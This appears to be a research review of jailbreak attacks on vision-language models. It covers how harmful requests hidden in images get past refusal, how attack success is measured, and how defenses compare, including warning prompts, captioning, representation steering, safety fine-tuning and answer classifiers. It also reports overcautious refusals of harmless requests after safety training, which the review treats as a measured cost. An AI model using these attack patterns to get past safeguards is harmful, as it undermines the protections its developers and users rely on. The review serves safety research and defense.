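*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models both give harmful answers 50 percent of the time and a judge is 80 percent accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. This happens if the judge catches 90 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, but catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent for the second model. The same could happen between cells of the four-cell test, for instance if a judge handles answers containing code differently from plain prose. A judge with the same error rates in every cell would distort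 the results less. If it caught 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless ones, it would shrink an excess of 15 points to 12.

Das and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if either of two judges gave it at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity. When they replaced one of the judges, GPT-4, with Mistral-7B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 77.3 to 67.5 percent for GPT-4o and from 82.3 to 68.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but barely changed for LLaVA-7B. The new pair's results also contradicted a main conclusion, that harmful answers increased from the second turn to the third in every model, because LLaVA-13B's rate fell from 24.4 to 16.5 percent. A manual check of 65 GPT-4o answers found 45 harmful, which was closer to the original judges' count of 48 than to the new pair's.

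The choice of requests can matter just as much. HADES covers five categories, and GPT-4V's average of 15.1 percent combines a rate of 2 percent for animal abuse and self-harm with a rate of about 24 percent for the other three. The benchmark in the multi-turn study covers 13 categories, including legal, financial and health advice, where a helpful answer isn't always harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests for text models, where only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's rules. For requests involving code, *Code as a Weapon* (2026) warns that refusal rates from different datasets aren't directly comparable when the datasets mix requests for programs and requests for information.

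More attempts also raise the rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 90 attempts give a 60 percent chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first score came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second came from a single answer. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts, an attack that had led another by 32 points ended up 50 points behind it.

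Li, Guo and colleagues allowed up to five tries with open models, but not with Gemini Pro Vision or GPT-4V. They stopped when the model read the words in the image correctly, not when it gave a harmful answer, so the formula would overstate the effect. The extra tries still gave the open models more chances to understand the request.

Two studies can disagree even when they use the same requests. Li, Guo and colleagues sent the 750 HADES requests to Gemini Pro Vision as plain text and got no harmful answers, but Liu, Tang and colleagues got harmful answers at a rate of 21.6 percent. The second result adds to the suspicion that the first study got none because its requests never reached the model.

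Copying figures between papers adds further errors. Liu, Tang and colleagues report that PiCo outperformed HADES on the fully tuned LLaVA-1.5, by 81.1 to 68.1 percent. But Li, Guo and colleagues measured the 68.1 percent rate with ordinary web photographs, before they tried HADES. The full HADES attack reached 90.3 percent, which would put it ahead of PiCo.

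## Do the models of 2026 still refuse less when a request comes through an image?

Some models of 2026 still refuse less in some tests when a request comes through an image. In other tests, the same models give more harmful answers when the request is text. The gap was consistent in LLaVA but now varies in both size and direction. Developers' documents show image safety improving or holding steady in most recent models, but they can't be used to compare images and text directly.

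### What developers publish

Developers describe a new model's training and safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a short section on vision, which gives the share of safe answers to disallowed requests that combine text with an image. GPT-6 Astra generally scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It scored lower on hate, but not by a statistically significant amount.

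Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on the text test. But OpenAI built that test from difficult conversations that its existing models hadn't handled well, so a model could score lower on text than on images just because the text test is harder. A fair comparison would need text versions of the image requests, and the vision section describes none.

OpenAI's models already scored close to the maximum on image requests in 2025. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores between 93.5 and 100 percent for four of them in six categories of harm. GPT-4o scored 94.6 percent on illicit content. But it gave harmful answers to 52.7 percent of requests in the PiCo attack, so a high score on ordinary requests is a poor predictor of how a model handles disguised ones.

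Google reports text and image safety separately, but only as changes from an earlier model. The table combines Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for a model from September, with five earlier cards, the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. The figures are changes in percentage points on automated tests of whether answers follow Google's safety policies. A minus sign means fewer violations, going by the latest cards, where lower is better.

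| Model | Compared with | Change on text | Change on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −21.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | 0 |

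Google doesn't publish the rates behind these changes. A zero in the last column means that the model gives unsafe answers to image requests as often as its predecessor did, which could be almost never or often. Adding up the changes across cards wouldn't give a reliable total, because Google revises its tests between models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must have violated the policies in at least 21.7 percent of its answers on the image test, because the new model's rate was 21.7 points lower and a rate can't fall below zero. The new model's rate of unjustified refusals on borderline requests was also 14.4 points lower, which suggests that it didn't become safer just by refusing more often.

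Text and image safety can also get worse at different rates. According to the news report *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor by 4.1 percent on text safety and 9.6 percent on image safety.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 maintained high rates of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests and rarely refused benign ones. That summary doesn't separate requests with images from requests without them.

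Outside researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and six other models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026). According to the project's web summary, GPT-5.2 scored highest on benchmarks that combine images and text, with 92.14 percent safe answers. Models did well on requests in which the picture and the words are harmless separately but unsafe together. They did much worse on memes whose harm depends on cultural knowledge, with scores as low as 44 percent. Models also sometimes gave usable dangerous details while presenting the answer as a neutral analysis of the picture.

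### The same requests as images and as text

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden harmful requests in image and text form. In one pairing, the image version succeeded more often than the text version on Claude Haiku 4.5 (40.9 against 10.7 percent, best of five attempts) and about equally often on Gemini 3.1 Pro (14.5 against 15.1 percent). In another pairing, the text version succeeded more often on every model that had results for both.

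The percentages in the first pairing fit a set of 159 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 would then have given harmful answers to 65 requests as images and 17 as text, while the two Gemini results would differ by one request. Claude's gap was 30 percentage points when counting the best of five attempts, but only 11 points with a single attempt, at 15.1 percent for images and 4.4 percent for text.

The study has four pairings and six models, with both results available for 23 of the 24 combinations. Images got more harmful answers in 11 of them and text in 12, and the average difference is less than half a point. If each result is based on about 150 requests, 12 of the 23 differences are too large to be chance, and they split evenly, six in each direction. (Two of the pairings share the same text results, so the comparisons aren't fully independent.)

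That average combines results that vary widely within single models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 30 points worse with images in one pairing and 26 points better with them in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no difference in the first pairing but was 27 and 30 points worse with images in two others.

In 2024, the HADES attack got harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5 at a rate of 90.3 percent, but it averaged only 13.2 percent across the six newer models that Azulay and colleagues tested. Their tests used different requests and judges and counted only complete, usable answers, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Another attack, FigStep, still reached 45.9 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1 percent on the larger of two Qwen3-VL models, though only 3.8 percent on GPT-5.2.

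### Does text safety training fail to carry over?

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text "does not automatically generalize" to harm conveyed visually. The 30-point gap in Claude Haiku 4.5 supports this, because one clear failure is enough to show that the transfer isn't automatic. But images got more harmful answers than matched text in fewer than half of the comparisons, which is evidence against the stronger claim that what a model learns from text gives it little protection against images.

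Similar rates for images and text don't prove that refusal training carried over from text to images. In the first pairing, the larger Qwen3-VL model gave harmful answers to 86.2 percent of the requests as images and 86.8 percent as text. The rates were close because the model usually failed to refuse in either form. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had almost no gap, but it gave harmful answers to only about 15 percent of the requests in each form.

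Developers may also have trained these models to refuse harmful requests that include images, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V in 2023. In the first pairing, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 8.2 percent of the image requests and 5.7 percent of the text ones. Its refusal training on text might have carried over to images, or OpenAI might have separately trained it to refuse image requests. We can't tell which from these results.

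The cases where text requests got past refusal more often than image requests suggest that the problem isn't specific to images. All the requests in this test were disguised, including the text ones, and models failed to refuse many of them in both forms. This fits the gap in safety training that *Jailbroken* calls mismatched generalisation, since a particular model's safety training may cover an unusual piece of text less well than an image.

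A developer could test whether refusal transfers from text to images by giving a model safety training on text only, then measuring how often it refuses the same requests as images. This would have to be an experimental model, since a released one needs safety training on images too. OpenAI already does something similar for jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker model whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so the results show whether Astra can resist attacks it hasn't trained on.

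### Did the model refuse, or fail to understand?

A model can avoid giving a harmful answer because it refuses or because it doesn't understand the request. If partial answers are left aside, the two causes combine roughly as follows:

unsafe-response rate = U × A

where U is the share of requests the model understands, and A is the share of those that it answers harmfully.

Suppose a model understands 90 percent of harmful text requests and answers a quarter of those, so its unsafe-response rate on text is 22.5 percent. It understands 40 percent of harmful image requests and answers half of those, for a rate of 20 percent. The model looks slightly safer with images, but it is twice as likely to answer an image request it understands as a text request it understands. If its vision improved until it understood 90 percent of the image requests, and nothing else changed, its unsafe-response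 rate on images would rise to 45 percent.

Something like this may have happened in the pairing where text always did better. Azulay and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, misunderstandings, partial answers and complete harmful answers, and the models misunderstood the image versions more often than the text versions. The lower attack success rates with images are therefore weak evidence that the models refused more. The researchers warn that attacks that now fail because of poor visual reasoning could become more effective as models improve.

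In the first pairing, 89 percent of the text requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 got no complete harmful answer. The lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* describes all of these as refusals, but the figure also includes misunderstandings and partial answers. OpenAI's image test has a similar limitation, because a model that misreads a picture and replies harmlessly scores the same as one that recognises the harm.

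Even a separate count of misunderstandings is somewhat uncertain. Azulay and colleagues used three AI judges, which all agreed on 84.3 percent of 3,975 evaluations. Of the 624 disagreements, 221 were about whether an answer was a misunderstanding or a complete harmful answer, and only 24 were about whether it was a refusal or a complete harmful answer. The judges distinguished refusals from harmful answers quite reliably, but were less reliable in deciding whether the model had understood the task.

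The results are mixed on whether better vision makes models less safe. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far fewer harmful answers than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on text (19.0 against 58.8 percent) but more on images (48.6 against 32.8 percent), which would make sense if Pro refused more often but also understood more of the images. In the first pairing, though, Pro was much safer than Flash with images (14.5 against 97.5 percent). The larger Qwen3-VL model also had a slightly lower rate with images than the smaller one in all four pairings.

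Better vision should make models safer when the request is ordinary and the danger appears only in the image. A model that can't distinguish a red light from a green one may tell a pedestrian to cross. Models may score low on memes for a similar reason, if they miss the cultural reference that makes the picture harmful. Poor image understanding makes a model safer only when the model has to understand the image to know what the user wants.

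Azulay and colleagues also looked for signs that a model can recognize harm without refusing. In preliminary measurements, disguised image requests produced a much weaker refusal signal in the later layers than openly harmful images did, even though the harmful concept was still detectable inside Qwen3-VL-8B. Wei, Li and colleagues described a similar pattern in older models. If the finding holds up, better image recognition alone wouldn't restore the refusals.

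### Does joint training from the start help?

If refusal weakens because developers attach a vision encoder to a finished language model, training one network on images and text from the beginning might help. The network could learn similar representations for a picture and its description before safety training, and refusals learned from text might then apply to both.

Indirect evidence suggests that training a model on images from the start doesn't reliably remove the gap. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as natively multimodal, a term for models trained on several kinds of input together. The two Qwen3-VL models instead combine a vision encoder with an existing language model. Gemini's rates with images and text were almost equal in the first pairing, but it had gaps of 27 and 30 points in two others, where the Qwen models were between 2 and 22 points worse with images.

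Training a model on images from the start might still narrow the gap in refusal between image and text requests. Gemini and Qwen differ in size, data and safety training, and any of these differences could hide a benefit. Safety data alone can have a large effect, since two versions of LLaVA with the same architecture reacted in opposite ways to a blank image after different training. A fair test would be to train two models of the same size on the same data, one with images from the start and one with images added later, and give both the same text-only safety training.

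### Which tested models have been replaced?

At least three of the six models in the paired test, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have newer counterparts from the same developers. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Update to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025) and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four Flash models newer than Gemini 3 Flash, the latest being Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also lists Gemini 4 Argon, from October, which is newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

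Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest gap in the first pairing, is a small, inexpensive model. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 is from a larger, more capable line, so its results wouldn't show whether a new Haiku has the same weakness. The weights of the Qwen3-VL models are public, so people can keep running them after Alibaba releases a successor.

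## Which repairs restore refusal, and at what cost?

Safety training with images, a check on the finished answer, and a correction to the model's representations have each restored most of the missing refusals in LLaVA-1.5, with little measured loss of ordinary ability in the best cases. Defensive prompts and captions also restore many refusals, but they can reduce ordinary ability much more, depending on how researchers apply them. Almost none of the tests included harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the repaired models may be more overcautious than the results suggest.

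### Five repairs on one model

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei and colleagues compared five repairs on the same requests. None of them retrains the model. AdaShield adds a warning to the request, and ECSO replaces the image with a caption. ShiftDC, CMRM and JRS-Rem (Wei and colleagues' own method) change the model's representations while it processes the request.

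The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The HADES columns give the unsafe-response rate in percent for images that combine a generated picture with written key words. MME and ScienceQA measure ordinary abilities, and higher scores are better.

| Repair | HADES, harm in the text | HADES, harm only in the image | MME | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 67.0 | 1754.9 | 64.0 |
| AdaShield | 29.0 | 35.2 | 1292.3 | 39.5 |
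| ECSO | 31.6 | 44.1 | 1505.9 | 57.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 60.4 | 1573.0 | 64.1 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 52.6 | 679.8 | 45.2 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 35.3 | 1754.9 | 64.0 |

MME has 14 tasks and asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Each task gives up to 100 points for accuracy on individual questions and up to 100 for getting both questions about an image right. Random guessing would score about 1,050, and answering "yes" every time would score 700. AdaShield therefore removed about two-thirds of LLaVA's lead over random guessing, and ECSO removed about a third. With CMRM, LLaVA scored no better than if it had given the same answer to every question.

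JRS-Rem did best when the text stated the harm, and it didn't change either ability score. When only the image revealed the harm, the unsafe-response rate with JRS-Rem was 35.3 percent, the same as with a simple written warning. JRS-Rem had a clearer lead on MM-SafetyBench requests of this second kind, with an unsafe-response rate of 19.1 percent, compared with 26.8 percent for ECSO and 45.8 percent for AdaShield.

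Wei and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and not always in their strongest form. They used the fixed version of AdaShield's warning and left out the ECSO step that decides whether an image needs a caption. They also estimated JRS-Rem's direction from HADES, the dataset in the table, although they excluded the requests used for the estimate from the test. This gave their method little advantage, since the HADES rate rose only from 12.4 percent to 13.2 percent with a direction from MM-SafetyBench and 13.6 percent with one from RedTeam2K, another set of harmful requests.

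The largest model tested has 19 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones. Newer models also needed less repair. Without repair, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2.4 percent of the HADES requests. JRS-Rem lowered this to 0.9 percent, but the model's ScienceQA score fell from 86.8 to 85.3.

### Warning the model in words

In *AdaShield*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote a short instruction to place before the user's request. It tells the model to examine the image for text or objects that suggest harm, and then to consider the image and the request together. If the content is harmful, the model should answer "I am sorry", and otherwise it should carry out the request. They included the clause about carrying out the request because earlier defensive prompts had made models refuse harmless requests.

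This fixed warning worked poorly for legal, financial and health topics, so Wang and colleagues added an adaptive version. Whenever the warning fails on a training example, a second language model uses the failed warning and the harmful answer to write a better warning. The successful warnings go into a pool, and each new request gets the one written for the most similar example. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), the adaptive version can also leave out the warning when a request doesn't resemble any harmful example. This should reduce the loss of ability that Wei and colleagues measured with the fixed warning.

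The measured benefit varies widely between studies. In *MMJ-Bench* (2024), the fixed warning cut LLaVA-1.5's unsafe-response rate on MM-SafetyBench from 27 to 1.5 percent, and the adaptive one cut it to 0.6 percent. Wei and colleagues measured a drop from 67.2 to 45.8 percent on the MM-SafetyBench requests whose harm is only in the image. The rates without a warning already differ by 40 points, so the two studies must differ in their judges, requests or other settings.

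A warning doesn't change the image vectors, so it doesn't narrow the modality gap at the input. Its success suggests that the model still has the ability to refuse but fails to use it. When the harm is only in the image, the model must also be getting some information about the harm from the image vectors. This fits the finding by Qu and colleagues that models often identify unsafe content without judging it unsafe.

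However, the warning could also work by making the model more cautious about every request. With the warning, LLaVA lost 24.5 points on ScienceQA, a set of harmless school science questions. Wei and colleagues don't say how many of those points were lost to refusals rather than wrong answers. The 19-billion-parameter InternVL-Chat lost much less, falling from 81.4 to 78.6. A more capable model may be better at following the warning only when it applies.

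### Replacing the image with a caption

If images weaken refusal because they reach the backbone in an unfamiliar form, turning them into words should help. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a method based on this idea, ECSO, on five models. The model first answers the request as usual, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model writes a caption of the image that covers what the request asks about. It then answers the request again with the caption in place of the image and an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

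The check on the first answer limits the loss in performance. Gou and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly flagged its answers to only 0.5 percent of the MME questions, so it nearly always answered from the image. Its MME score was 1,863 without ECSO and 1,865 with it. Wei and colleagues left out the check because any repair could include one, so their version captioned every image. The 249 points LLaVA lost in their test therefore come from always using captions, which can omit the detail a question asks about.

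On MM-SafetyBench, ECSO cut LLaVA's unsafe-response rate from 51 to 14 percent, averaged over eight categories of harm. (The paper gives the starting rate as 68 percent, but this doesn't match the figures for the separate categories.) The final rate was lower than the 18 percent for text-only requests, so ECSO did more than restore the level of safety LLaVA shows on text. Gou and colleagues attribute the extra safety to the instruction to be harmless.

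"Eyes Closed, Safety On" also tested how much removing the image matters, using VLSafe, where the harmful content is in the text. LLaVA originally gave harmless answers to about 20 percent of these requests. ECSO raised this to 91.8 percent, or to 85.6 percent when the second attempt included the image as well as the caption. Putting the image back lowered the rate by about 6 points, which is direct evidence that the image interferes with refusal. But about 65 of the 71 points gained remained with the image present, so most of the improvement must have come from the caption, the second attempt or the instruction. Removing the image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the image.

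### Moving the representation back

CMRM, from Liu, Shang and colleagues, is the most direct test of the idea that images push requests into unfamiliar territory. It estimates the push with a blank image and subtracts it:

h_corrected = h(image, text) − α [h(blank image, text) − h(text)]

Here h is the representation at the last input position of a layer, and α sets the strength. If the image is blank and α is 1, the formula gives h(text), the representation without an image. Any other image keeps the part of its effect that a blank image doesn't have.

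In the paper's own tests on VLSafe, the correction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe-response rate with blank images from 56.9 to 1.2 percent, about the same as the 1.9 percent for text alone. The correction's formula almost guarantees this match. The drop from 61.5 to 3.2 percent with the original photographs is more informative because those images have content. The ScienceQA score fell only from 68.0 to 66.1.

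Wei and colleagues got a much worse result with CMRM on HADES. This may be partly because the photographs in VLSafe are harmless, while the HADES images show the harmful subject and name it in writing. CMRM is designed to preserve an image's content, so it also preserves any effect that content has on refusal. Li, Guo and colleagues had found that related harmful images weaken refusal more than blank ones.

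This can't explain why the model also lost most of its ability to answer questions about images. Liu, Shang and colleagues warn that values of α above 1 push representations too far and make the model malfunction. All three models Wei and colleagues tested scored between 640 and 702 on MME, so their version of CMRM may have overcorrected similarly. Their results are therefore weak evidence against the original method.

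ShiftDC corrects representations along Zou and colleagues' safe direction, and JRS-Rem corrects them along Wei and colleagues' refusal-to-jailbreak direction. On HADES requests whose text states the harm, ShiftDC lowered the attack success rate by 12 points and JRS-Rem lowered it by 72.5. If the image worked mainly by making these requests look safe, ShiftDC should have done much better. ShiftDC's results varied between models, though, and in ShareGPT4V it lowered the rate from 71.7 to 26.5 percent.

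JRS-Rem's success is weaker evidence about what weakened refusal, because pushing a request towards refusal can work whatever the cause. The method uses a threshold to exempt most harmless requests from the correction. When Wei and colleagues set this threshold to zero, LLaVA's ScienceQA score fell from 64.0 to 59.3, while its MME score barely changed. The threshold therefore protects ordinary abilities, but these tests consist of ordinary questions, which rarely come near it. Harmless questions about knives or medicines might cross it more often. Testing JRS-Rem on such questions would show whether it restores the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or simply produces more refusals.

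*VLM-Guard* takes its directions from text alone. It uses LLaVA-1.5-7B's representations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, all without images, and finds the directions in which the two groups' representations differ most. When a new request looks harmful along the main direction, the method strengthens that part of the request's representation to make a refusal more likely. The next table gives unsafe-response rates in percent, with 100 requests in each column.

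| Method | Text only | Text with a blank image | Harm that depends on image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 34 | 72 |
| Written reminder to be responsible | 12 | 32 | 10 |
| VLM-Guard | 4 | 6 | 6 |

VLM-Guard cancels the effect of the blank image and also makes the model more cautious in general. Cancelling that effect alone would return the rate in the second column to about 15 percent, but it fell to 6 percent, and the rate on plain text fell too. Even so, the results show that directions learned from text still affect refusal when an image is present.

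It is unknown how much this caution reduces the model's usefulness, because the developers measured only perplexity, which shows how predictable the answers are to another language model. Perplexity rose slightly with blank images, from 12.2 to 13.1, so the answers remained fairly fluent. But a fluent refusal of a harmless question would also have low perplexity.

All the methods that correct representations need access to the inside of the model. A developer or anyone running a model with public weights could use them, but a customer who can only send requests to a company's model could not. Prompts and captions don't need this access.

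### Safety training with and without images

Developers can also train the model to refuse when an image is present. Zong and colleagues built a dataset called VLGuard and used it to do this with LLaVA. Liu, Shang and colleagues used VLGuard as a reference point for CMRM. Mixing VLGuard into LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual training lowered the unsafe-response rate on VLSafe from 61.5 to 2.0 percent, and fine-tuning the finished model on it lowered the rate to 0.2 percent. ScienceQA scores stayed within about a point of the original.

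Training on text alone seemed to work equally well in some studies, which is surprising if refusals learned from text don't carry over to images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, suspected that the tests were at fault. They used Llama Guard to classify the requests in four safety datasets with and without their images. In VLSafe, it classified 91.35 percent of the requests as harmful with the image, and nearly all of those (91.08 percent of the dataset) as harmful from the text alone. The differences were similarly small in the other three datasets. A model could therefore refuse almost all the harmful requests without using the image.

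They built VLSBench to remove this clue. GPT-4o and another model wrote harmful questions to go with images, and GPT-4o then reworded the questions until the text alone was harmless. The team kept the 2,241 pairs in which the question still matched the image and the combination was harmful. One pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about how much to use for fast results with "this equipment".

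Hu and colleagues trained models on either text alone or images with text, and tested them on both kinds of request. In the table, examples are requests with a suitable answer, and preferences are pairs of answers from which the model learns to favour the better one. The first two result columns give the percentage of safe answers, and MM-Vet measures open-ended visual ability.

| Model and safety training | VLSafe, harm in the text | VLSBench, harm not in the text | MM-Vet |
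|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 25.3 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Text examples | 99.6 | 14.0 | 30.6 |
| Image-text examples | 96.0 | 21.3 | 25.8 |
| Text preferences | 98.0 | 14.0 | 30.2 |
| Image-text preferences | 99.9 | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 77.5 | 13.8 | 53.8 |
| Text examples | 99.9 | 67.4 | 46.5 |
| Image-text examples | 99.2 | 78.4 | 30.3 |

Training on text was enough to restore refusal when the question itself revealed the harm, even though every VLSafe request included an image. An image therefore doesn't prevent a model from using refusals it learned from text. Lee and colleagues had found little such transfer, but their training was less effective.

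On VLSBench, text training did worse than training with images in both models. The closest comparison is between the two kinds of preference data, because Hu and colleagues took both from the same source and hid the images for the text version. Training with images led to 27.0 percent safe answers, compared with 14.0 percent when the images were hidden. But hiding an image also removes its content, so some of the text examples may have made little sense. Replacing each image with a caption would have been a fairer control.

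Text training carried over fairly well in Qwen2-VL, raising the share of safe answers by 54 percentage points, compared with 65 for image-text training. In LLaVA, text examples produced about half the gain of image-text examples, though both gains were small. Text training may have carried over better in Qwen2-VL because that model interprets images better.

These results suggest that gaps in safety training explain much of the problem. A model needs examples in which the image determines whether a request is harmful, and text-only training can't provide them directly. Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether their training moved image and text representations closer together, so the results don't show whether the modality gap has to shrink for such training to work.

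Safety training can also make models less useful in ways that some tests don't measure. Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell by more than 23 points after training on image-text examples, although LLaVA's fell by only 4. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the LLaVA model that Zong and colleagues trained on VLGuard refused more than half of the harmless requests that sounded risky. In an extreme case, Hu and colleagues used a method called unlearning to train LLaVA away from harmful text answers. On VLSafe, 99.5 percent of the model's answers were safe, but it scored zero on MME because it repeated itself.

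The repairs that require no training gave mixed results on VLSBench. A safety prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 6.6 to 44.5 percent safe answers on 500 of the pairs, more than any of the training methods achieved on the full set. Replacing images with captions raised Qwen2-VL from 16.0 to 22.5 percent on 200 pairs, but lowered InternVL2.5-8B from 17.0 to 11.5 percent. If the text is harmless and the danger depends on a visual detail, a caption helps only if it mentions that detail and the model links it to the danger.

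### Checking the answer

A classifier can check the answer before the user sees it. To test whether a model could check its own answers, Gou and colleagues collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, using GPT-4 and a manual check to sort them. LLaVA classified these answers with more than 95 percent accuracy, with or without the image. The same model had given harmful answers to about four-fifths of the harmful VLSafe requests when the images were included.

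This works because the answer is text. A picture may be the only thing that reveals what a request is about, but useful instructions usually have to name the materials and describe the steps. The classifier therefore receives the harmful content as text, the form that safety training covers best. The model already connected the picture with the words when it wrote the answer, so the classifier doesn't have to, and the distance between image and text representations doesn't need to shrink.

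LLaVA's accuracy shows that visual training hadn't erased its knowledge of what is harmful. But the model may not have recognised the harm before it answered, because the harm was less explicit in the request than in the finished answer.

Even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the model gives harmful answers to 85 of them. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those answers would stop about 81. If it flagged 0.5 percent of the harmless requests, the rate for LLaVA on MME, it would stop about 500 ordinary answers, or about six for every harmful answer it stopped.

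The effect of a false alarm depends on whether the model refuses or tries again. LLaVA scored 1,847 on MME when Gou and colleagues replaced every flagged answer with a refusal, and 1,865 when the model tried again with a caption. Both are close to the 1,863 it scored without any check. Checking also takes time, because the model has to finish an answer before the classifier can judge the whole of it.

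The choice of classifier also matters, because some general chat models miss most harmful answers when used as classifiers. Other systems check the request instead of the answer. *SHIELD*, by Ren, Dras and Naseem, uses a classifier to decide whether to block a request, reframe it or pass it on, and adds a safety prompt suited to the kind of harm. This avoids waiting for an answer, but the classifier must recognise harm that only the image reveals.

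An answer classifier has a similar problem when the answer is harmless on its own. For example, if a user asks whether it's safe to cross the road and only the image shows that the traffic light is red, the dangerous answer is "yes". A text-only classifier can't detect the danger, and one that also processes the image has to make the same judgement the model got wrong. Harm can also be hard to detect in long conversations, where each answer may look acceptable by itself. *LLaVAShield* reports that moderation designed for single turns, or for only text or only images, is less effective in multi-turn conversations that combine text and images.
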